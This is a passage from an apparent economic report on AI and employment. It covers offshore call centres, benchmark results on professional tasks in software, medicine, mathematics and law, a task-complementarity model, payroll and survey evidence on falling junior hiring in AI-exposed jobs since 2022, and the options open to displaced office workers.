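Low wages may also protect offshore workers for a while. Rogelberg puts pay at about $2,866 a month for an American call-centre worker and between $243 and $1,948 for a Filipino one. If both work 160 hours a month and resolve six cases an hour, the American earns about $3 per case, and a Filipino paid $1,000 a month earns about $1. Gartner predicts that by 2030 a case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, according to Sellers. At that price, AI would cost at least as much as the American's wages and about three times as much as the Filipino's. The prediction could easily prove too high,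 because AI prices have been falling quickly.

Slok attributes the growth to rising demand. As AI makes each conversation cheaper, companies serve more customers through more channels and buy more call-centre work. This scale effect may well be helping the Philippines. But Revelio finds that the number of call-centre workers is falling worldwide, which suggests that the effect is not strong enough to make up for the work AI takes over. Slok also points out that unemployment has fallen in the Philippines and India since 2021, but national unemployment rates are a poor test of what is happening in one industry, and the comparison starts in a pandemic year.

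The Philippine industry has become less optimistic since 2022, when it aimed for 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. It now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion, and the lower end would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. The association's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the change to AI, changes in client behaviour and stronger foreign competition. Revenue per worker is about $23,500 in both plans, so the industry seems to expect less business than it once did, not just fewer workers doing the same amount.

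Cavell also expects the number of agents to grow despite automation, by 1.5 million worldwide by 2029. It estimates that the increase would be 1.9 million larger without automation. If Revelio is right that the total is already falling, even this smaller increase looks doubtful.

Official American figures for clerical work more broadly are mixed. In the employer survey, office and administrative support lost about 4 percent of its jobs between May 2023 and May 2025, while the household survey shows growth from 2024 to 2025. Neither change is good evidence of a trend. Both totals also include couriers and letter carriers, so they could easily hide changes in clerks' employment.

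## How far AI does skilled professional work

A secretary's daughter who became a programmer, a lawyer or a doctor in the 1990s entered work that computers made more valuable. By late 2026, AI could do parts of all three jobs, and it could do some of those parts at least as well as trained professionals. It is harder to tell how much of each job those parts make up, because most tests leave out dealing with clients and deciding what needs to be done.

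### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced workers wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Judges from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of these comparisons.

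Stronger models are now available, but their results are harder to compare with people's. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes models released as late as November, but ranks them only against each other.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test of AI built from 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needed a one-minute animated advertisement. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent.

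The best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Both tests use a professional's finished work as the standard, so the gap between 84.9 and 6.3 percent comes mostly from differences in the tasks. Many of the freelance projects require animation, architecture or 3D software, which AI agents still operate poorly. GDPval's instructions can also be very detailed. The instructions for drawing a touring band's stage plan, for example, specify each musician's equipment, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes and how to number the inputs. Somebody had already found out what the band wanted, which can be a large part of the job.

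Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole digital job. They still expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that involves direct contact with a client. Wan and colleagues note that GDPval covers less than 5 percent of American occupations, although OpenAI chose ones with large total wages.

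The freelance projects also show why somebody has to check the work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to find out. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of human reviewers, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did.

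The testers capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per project. If every attempt had reached that limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950 including failed attempts ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. This is an upper bound, since many attempts cost less than the limit and prices are falling.

### Software

Programming usually pays well, and a programmer's work is easy for a model to read, run and test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a test of whether AI can write changes that the people responsible for a program would accept. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had more than 20 developers build tasks from open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a change must work, come with good tests, stay within the scope of the request and follow the project's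 style. A solution that fails an essential requirement gets no credit.

The instructions don't state every requirement. For example, a request may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a careful programmer would fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5 percent. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. These are average scores, so they don't mean maintainers would accept half of the changes.

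The test has no human results for comparison, and human programmers might not score perfectly either. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference answer differs from the change the project had accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding small faults in the original code.

AI has done far better at rewriting whole programs in another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the move in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer gave the AI most of its direction, with a team in support. That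 engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Rewriting existing software is unusually well suited to AI because the old program shows what the new one should do. If the two behave differently, the new one is usually wrong, and software can find many of these differences automatically. A team designing a new product has no old version to compare it with.

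Google DeepMind's experience is probably closer to ordinary development. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). That figure counts changes rather than hours. A change that used to take an engineer a day would still count if it now took twenty minutes of steering, even though the company might need far fewer engineers to make the same number of changes.

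### Medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

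The physicians could use reference materials, but a generalist with such a puzzling patient would normally call a specialist, so the comparison understates what medicine as a whole can do. In the study's second set, which had more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent, so its lead doesn't depend on rare diseases.

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. Doctors also have to examine patients, notice when they are playing down their drinking, and persuade them to accept treatment they don't want. Simulated cases also leave out patients who miss appointments or get worse while waiting for a scan. The results are strong evidence that AI can do the reasoning medical students spend years learning, but much weaker evidence that a hospital could run with fewer doctors.

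### Mathematics

Some of AI's work in mathematics goes beyond what any person had managed. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Two months earlier, OpenAI published results on the gaps between primes. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186.

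People still had work to do on some of these results. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas had come entirely from AI, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

AI is also taking over some of the work of verifying proofs. A proof can be formalised, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every line. Anthropic reports that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians can check such a proof with software, without having to trust the model that wrote it. Few other professions have a comparable way to check work, so success in mathematics may not carry over to work in which experts disagree about the right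 answer.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. The survey measures expectations rather than lost jobs, though lower expectations can be enough to make a student leave for another career. Worried people may also have been more likely to respond.

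### Legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a test with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. In a similar public task, an AI agent has to read the contracts of a company that is about to be bought, find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the team handling the deal. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on the task's list (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026).

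Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) in November. It met 96.3 percent of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. As in the simulated bank, small failure rates add up. If an agent had a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all the criteria in a 35-criterion task about 27 percent of the time.

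An AI-written report can cover nearly everything it should and still mislead the client. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for invented facts, and one serious invention reduces a task's score to zero. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra (96.0 percent against 94.4) but averaged 1.68 serious inventions per task and scored only 8.9 percent.

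Language models did the grading in both versions, and neither gives a lawyer's score for comparison. A junior lawyer's first draft might well fail under the same rule. The larger problem for a firm is that it can't tell in advance which 4 percent of the criteria the draft has missed, so a senior lawyer has to check the whole report, even though the AI produced it in half an hour for about $11.

### When automating one step makes the others worth more

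In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed. The economist Michael Kremer later used the name for production in which one bad step can ruin everything else. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, output is the product of the quality of every step:

*output* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

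A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps of a job. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

Suppose a lawyer has 12 hours to report on the contracts in a company sale. She has to find the important clauses, work out what they mean for the deal and advise the client. Her work on each of these steps has a quality of 0.7 if she spends four hours on it, 0.8 if she spends six and 0.95 if she spends all twelve. A perfect report would be worth $10,000 to the client, and the value falls in proportion to quality.

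| Who does the work | Find × interpret × advise | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer does everything | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | $3,430 |
| AI finds the clauses | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | $5,120 |
| AI finds and interprets them | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 | $6,080 |
| AI does everything but advises poorly | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 | $3,200 |
| AI does everything and advises fairly well | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | $5,120 |

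Automating the first two steps makes good advice more valuable. When the lawyer did everything, improving the advice from 0.7 to 0.95 would have added $1,225 to the report's value. With AI doing those two steps at 0.8, the same improvement adds $1,600. The report would have gained value even if AI had been no better than the lawyer at finding clauses, because she would have had more time for the rest.

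Whether the worker earns more depends on how many people can give good advice. If few can, employers have to compete for them, much as they did for the accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's research. If many can, the client or the firm keeps most of the gain.

The effect ends once AI does the last step well enough, even if the lawyer still does it better. Suppose her advice has a quality of 0.95, her 12 hours cost $1,200, and AI costs almost nothing. When AI's advice has a quality of 0.5, she adds $2,880 to the report's value and the firm keeps her. At 0.8, she adds only $960, less than she costs. The firm does better without her once AI's quality passes about 0.76.

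Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that simply add up tasks overstate job losses. But by the same reasoning, rising pay is a poor sign that a job is safe. A profession could prosper while AI does two of its three steps, as handloom weaving did before the power loom, and then lose much of its work within a few years once AI can do the third.

### Barriers in professional and clerical work

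Many of the barriers that keep AI from doing whole professional jobs are technical, and the rest are legal or social. Clerical jobs share some of these barriers but have less legal protection.

| Barrier | Professional work | Clerical and customer-facing work | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | The client may not know what to ask for | Company policy usually sets the outcome | Technical |
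| Checking | Often takes an expert | Software can check many records and totals | Mostly technical |
| Licences and liability | Some work needs a licensed person | The company is liable, but staff rarely need a licence | Legal |
| Trust | Clients may want a particular adviser | Some customers want any human being | Social |

Cognition finds that models have become very good at following detailed instructions but struggle to infer what a user wants and to foresee the long-term effects of a change. Models are improving in these areas. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions on its own and asks a question when the answer could change the result. Asking the right question is still difficult when the client has misunderstood the problem, for example when a company wants a tougher contract with a supplier that is about to go bankrupt.

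Work that pays people more isn't necessarily harder for AI. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval's comparisons, but completed only 37.4 percent of the tasks in Sierra's simulated bank. The two scores measure different things, since a tie with a person is enough in GDPval, while the bank's records have to be exactly right in Sierra's test. But the tasks also differ, because a customer service agent has to deal with a confused customer and badly organised rules at the same time, whereas the GDPval professional often starts with a complete brief. The better-paid work may therefore be easier to automate, even though people need more education to do it.

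The law distinguishes more clearly between the two kinds of work. An online shop needs no one's permission to let software answer its customers, but it remains responsible for the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The cost was a few hundred dollars, which a company can treat as an ordinary expense.

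A law firm usually can't use software in place of a lawyer in court, and a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Hospitals face similar limits, because prescribing most drugs requires a licensed person. Better models won't remove these rules by themselves, though they may strengthen the case for changing them. If AI keeps diagnosing emergency patients more accurately than physicians do, patients may begin to ask why a hospital isn't using it.

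Trust is harder to measure. A company using its savings to buy a rival may want an adviser it can call at any hour and sue for negligent advice. A patient with cancer may want to hear the diagnosis from a person, even if a machine made it. Such preferences could keep people in these jobs after AI can do the technical work, but preferences can change within a generation, and some clients will accept less human contact for a lower price.

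Neither the law nor clients' trust guarantees many jobs. A rule that a lawyer must approve a report doesn't specify how long the lawyer must spend on it. If AI writes a report that used to take a lawyer 12 hours, and checking it takes three, one lawyer can approve the same number of reports that four lawyers used to write. Unless clients order more reports, a firm can obey the rule with a quarter of the lawyers, and it may start by hiring fewer juniors.

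## Hiring and employment in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has weakened for people in their early twenties, but mostly not for their older colleagues. Employers that need fewer hours of work, such as a law firm, can produce roughly this pattern by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused, and one large national survey shows a much smaller change than payroll records do.

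### Six findings from payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company serving employers with more than 26 million American workers. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed group is by far the largest. In a similar sample, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) puts 38 percent of workers in that group and 6 percent in the least exposed group.

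Their first finding is that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which is why total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

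The gap has also widened. With data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15 percent.

Fourth, the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Call centres have also shrunk by not replacing people who leave. There may be exceptions, since researchers in California found some signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

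The fifth finding compares occupations by how people use AI, judging from conversations with Claude. In occupations where using AI to substitute for workers was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30, and small or absent for older workers. In occupations where using AI to complement workers was more common, employment grew slightly faster for workers in their forties, with no clear change for young workers.

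Employers have adjusted the number of young workers much more than their pay. Base pay has changed similarly in exposed and less exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in some exposed professions. Employers also tend to avoid cutting wages, so pay may adjust later.

The decline covers both clerical and professional work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports substantial losses among young software developers and young customer service workers, while the number of young home health aides grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed jobs also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30. Experience may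 therefore protect clerical workers less than professionals. Young women had steeper losses than young men because more of them work in exposed occupations.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early warning signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effects. Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways that could affect the results. To check some of these differences, the economists compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018.

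| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not clearly different from zero) |

Allowing for education makes the biggest difference. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. If employers have become less keen on recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted their studies, −18 would overstate AI's effect and −9 would be closer to the truth. But AI may affect graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Allowing for education would then remove part of AI's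 effect, and −18 would be closer.

Employment data alone can't settle which reading is right. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people lost jobs overall, and exposure to AI made little difference to how many. That fits a general problem for graduates, but it could also be because nearly all of these occupations are somewhat exposed.

Exposed jobs also began to lose ground before ChatGPT existed. They did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many people could do them from home, and their lead peaked in mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the two groups were roughly back to where they had stood in 2018 and 2019. The decline then continued for more than three years, so a return to normal doesn't explain all of it.

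The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, so higher borrowing costs are another possible cause of the early decline. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that AI models could do very little in 2022. It also reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for other influences, the losses among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then the models were much better and more firms were using them, so an effect of AI is more plausible from then on.

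A 2026 working paper by Lee Tucker for the US Census Bureau also provides evidence on interest rates. Tucker compared more and less exposed industries within states, using government records that give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations. By mid-2025, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the more exposed industries had fallen by 12.4 percent relative to the less exposed ones, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Tucker attributed up to a quarter of that fall to monetary policy, which would leave a fall of at least 9 percent unexplained. Part of the decline may reflect a pattern that predates ChatGPT. Meng and Chen also found similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, which language models could not have caused. Young people in these jobs evidently lose out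 whenever firms hire less, and the recent decline is unusual mainly because it came without a comparable recession.

National surveys give the strongest reason to doubt the size of the gap. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, which could easily be chance. ADP payroll records show a gap of 13 points over roughly the same period. The results are similar in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs.

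Part of this disagreement may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP sample also includes too many large firms and few very small ones. New firms created much of the work when computers spread, and young people may now be finding exposed jobs at firms the sample misses. The payroll figure of 19 percent is therefore a poor guide to the whole economy, although the direction of the change is fairly well supported.

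### Junior hiring at firms that use AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help to separate the effect of AI from a general hiring slump. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did this with American résumés and job advertisements. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of their 2026 paper, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. Firms also increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their advertisements for junior jobs. This change in the advertisements is hard to explain by interest rates alone, which would give firms a reason to hire fewer juniors but not to change what juniors do.

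In Denmark, the 2026 version of Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study also found that young workers were losing ground in exposed jobs, but the losses were unrelated to whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were directly replacing junior workers, we would expect larger losses at employers that encourage its use. This test is imperfect because people use chatbots without being told to, and a firm can stop hiring because it expects AI to improve. Still, the result is good evidence that a gap between age groups can appear without AI causing all of it.

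The American comparison has its own problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Some may buy it to help cut junior posts they already wanted to cut, while others may be ambitious companies that are growing anyway. SIEPR cites a study of business spending which found that firms that bought AI services increased their employment by 10 percent over the next two years. That study counted all employees, so its finding and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding about juniors could both be true.

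Remote work may also explain some of the change. A beginner who works from home learns more slowly and is worth less to an employer. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the shift to remote work could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a very similar analysis on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted the fall. The two teams used different records and defined junior workers differently, so neither result disproves the other.

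### Studies that find no clear job losses

Studies that group workers of all ages together mostly find little effect on employment. The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, regularly compares AI exposure with employment in the government's monthly household survey. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no link between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed the arrival of AI. A separate Budget Lab analysis, which adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, found no relationship either.

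SIEPR calculates that between 2022 and 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists, estimate that their comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would clearly show a recession confined to office workers that doubled unemployment in the most exposed jobs from 3 to 6 percent, but it would probably miss a rise of half a point. It also misses many people looking for a first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation and these people have none.

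They therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. In occupations with no observed exposure, the rate stayed at about 2 percent. In the most exposed occupations, it has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release, a fall that is barely statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The difference became visible in 2024, when the adjusted payroll figures also began to show notable losses. This result comes from a national survey, which weakens the objection that the hiring slowdown exists only at ADP's clients. Some of the young people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to university.

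Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a further jump in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching added nearly two points to the rate, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Because the study compares 2026 with 2022 to 2025, it tests for a sudden change and could miss a gradual worsening that began earlier.

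A Brookings review concludes that the evidence on AI and the labour market is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgement about what AI has caused. It is less convincing about whether junior hiring has slowed in exposed jobs, since payroll data, government records, résumés and a national survey all suggest it has.

The latest official figures show a weak job market without mass unemployment. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over twelve months and prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average hour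 of work bought slightly less. These figures do not separate the effects of AI from those of other causes, such as retirement and immigration policy.

### What the missing effect could still hide

A study may find no clear effect because there is none or because the data are too imprecise to show one. Meng and Chen calculated how large a loss could have gone undetected. They started with surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, in which employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour of use therefore saved a little over 20 minutes, or 0.36 of an hour in the version that matches the Budget Lab's study.

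Meng and Chen then considered an extreme case in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. If 1,000 bookkeeping clerks each use AI for a tenth of their working hours, their combined time with AI equals the hours of 100 full-time clerks. They save 36% of that time, which equals the work of about 36 clerks, so about 36 of the 1,000 jobs would disappear.

Meng and Chen's recalculation of the Budget Lab's comparison can't rule out a job loss of up to 0.39 of the time spent using AI, or about 39 jobs among the 1,000 clerks. If every minute saved had led to job cuts, 36 jobs would have been lost, and the comparison could have missed it. In their recalculation of a second study, the limit was 0.45 and the loss in this extreme case was 0.35, so that study could have missed it too.

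This doesn't mean those jobs have gone. In the recalculated Budget Lab comparison, employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1 percent faster than in the less exposed ones between early 2022 and early 2026, with a margin of error from about 5 percent slower to nearly 8 percent faster. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, growth would have been a little under 5 percent slower, which is just inside that range.

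The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and the calculation depends on several assumptions, including that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure score and that an hour of use has the same effect on employment in every job. Meng and Chen also chose parts of the method after seeing results. One variant seemed to rule out the extreme case until they ran it with many more simulated samples. The safest conclusion is that these surveys are too imprecise to distinguish between no job losses and losses equal to all the time saved.

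Even the extreme case is modest for the economy as a whole, because people still used AI for so little of their work. Savings of 2.2 percent across about 163 million American workers would equal roughly 3.6 million jobs. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, most people affected by a loss of that size would need to have found other work or stopped looking. But the surveys count only the time workers save by using AI themselves, so the extreme case leaves out the most direct kind of substitution, such as a chatbot that answers customers with no employee involved.

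### Why fewer junior jobs matter

A junior accountant checks hundreds of simple accounts and learns which odd figures are typing errors and which suggest fraud. A new support agent learns to handle angry callers by taking easy calls. Employers pay for this simple work because they need it done, and beginners learn by doing it. If AI does the simple work, employers who hire beginners are paying mostly to train them.

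Training is a poor investment for a firm because a junior who has learned the job can take the skill to a competitor. Each firm would rather hire people others have trained, but if all firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced workers. The payroll data partly support this concern. Among experienced workers, employment has grown faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, while young workers have done worse in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from books. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after allowing for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

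A shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 people a year and each stays for 40 years, so it has 40,000 members. If it took in 19 percent fewer people a year, after ten years it would have 1,900 fewer members, a drop of less than 5 percent. Employers and clients might hardly notice, although 1,900 people would have missed a career in the profession.

AI may also speed up learning. In the call-centre study of 2020 and 2021, beginners gained the most from AI-suggested replies. A trainee who can ask a model questions all day may need fewer years of routine practice. Firms may start training juniors again once experienced workers become scarce and expensive. But if AI can do the experienced workers' tasks by then, there may be no shortage, and the jobs that beginners would have trained for may not exist.

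Professional jobs gave earlier generations a way up from clerical work, but evidence since 2022 suggests that these jobs are becoming harder to enter. A 45-year-old programmer has so far kept her job. Most of the decline has been in hiring, which makes it harder for a receptionist's daughter to become a programmer. A receptionist who retrains at 40 faces the same problem because she would also start as a beginner, although the payroll data classify workers by age and can't show how older beginners are doing.

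Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, which may mean that some students are already changing their plans. The fall can't explain the loss of young programmers so far, because students who chose another subject that autumn would not have graduated yet, but it could reduce the number of new programmers towards the end of the decade. Some students may have given up too soon, since SIEPR reports that online advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. However, those advertisements include jobs for experienced developers, so a student choosing a degree can't tell from them whether employers will hire beginners four years later.

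## Where displaced office workers can go

A receptionist who retrains as a programmer has to find a first programming job while employers are hiring fewer beginners. She could also look for another office job, go into care work or a trade, do new work that AI has made necessary, or work where customers want to deal with a person. The value of each option depends on how many jobs there are, what they pay, how long the training takes and how soon machines could do the work too.

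### Into other office jobs

In middle-income countries, call centres have long been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work, but few of the people who leave them move up. Revelio Labs found that 10.8 percent of those who moved to other jobs went into technical support, software and data, or "customer success" (helping business clients get more out of a product), where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and the remaining two fifths or so went elsewhere.

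The figures include people who left by choice. Displaced workers probably do worse, since someone who resigns has often found a better offer first. The online profiles that Revelio uses may also miss some moves down, since a former call-centre agent who now drives a taxi has little reason to update their profile.

The number of better office jobs is still growing in these countries, but those jobs are also exposed to AI. The workers in the study of AI-suggested replies were technical support agents, and programmers rank first in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Someone who moves from a call centre into technical support may therefore have to change jobs again within a few years, as the English spinners did after taking up handloom weaving.

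In poorer countries, the most exposed jobs are a small share of employment. But according to an ILO paper that Revelio cites, they are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people have found steady work. Losing them would close off one of the few routes out of informal work, even though national employment figures would barely change.

### Care work and the trades

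American care work will probably have enough openings for displaced clerks who are willing to take them. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, more than any other occupational group. Over the same period, the Bureau projects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Those jobs would make up about a seventh of all job growth.

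The pay is much lower, though. The table uses the previous year's projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most New Jobs by Typical Entry-Level Education*.

| Occupation (US) | New jobs, 2024–34 | Median yearly pay | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 739,800 | $34,900 | High school diploma and short training on the job |
| Restaurant cooks | 217,000 | $36,830 | No formal requirement |
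| Light truck drivers | 78,900 | $44,140 | High school diploma |
| Electricians | 77,400 | $62,350 | High school diploma and a 4- or 5-year apprenticeship |
| Registered nurses | 166,100 | $93,600 | Bachelor's degree |
| Nurse practitioners | 128,400 | $129,210 | Master's degree |
| Software developers | 267,700 | $133,080 | Bachelor's degree |

A typical home health or personal care aide earns about a quarter less than a typical office support worker. The work is also harder on the body, since aides risk back injuries lifting clients in and out of bed, and some clients are violent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. A 2025 survey by the bureau found that two thirds of personal care aides have varying schedules and almost none can work from home. About 83 percent have to talk to clients or other outsiders more than once an hour, so a former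 customer service agent would bring useful experience.

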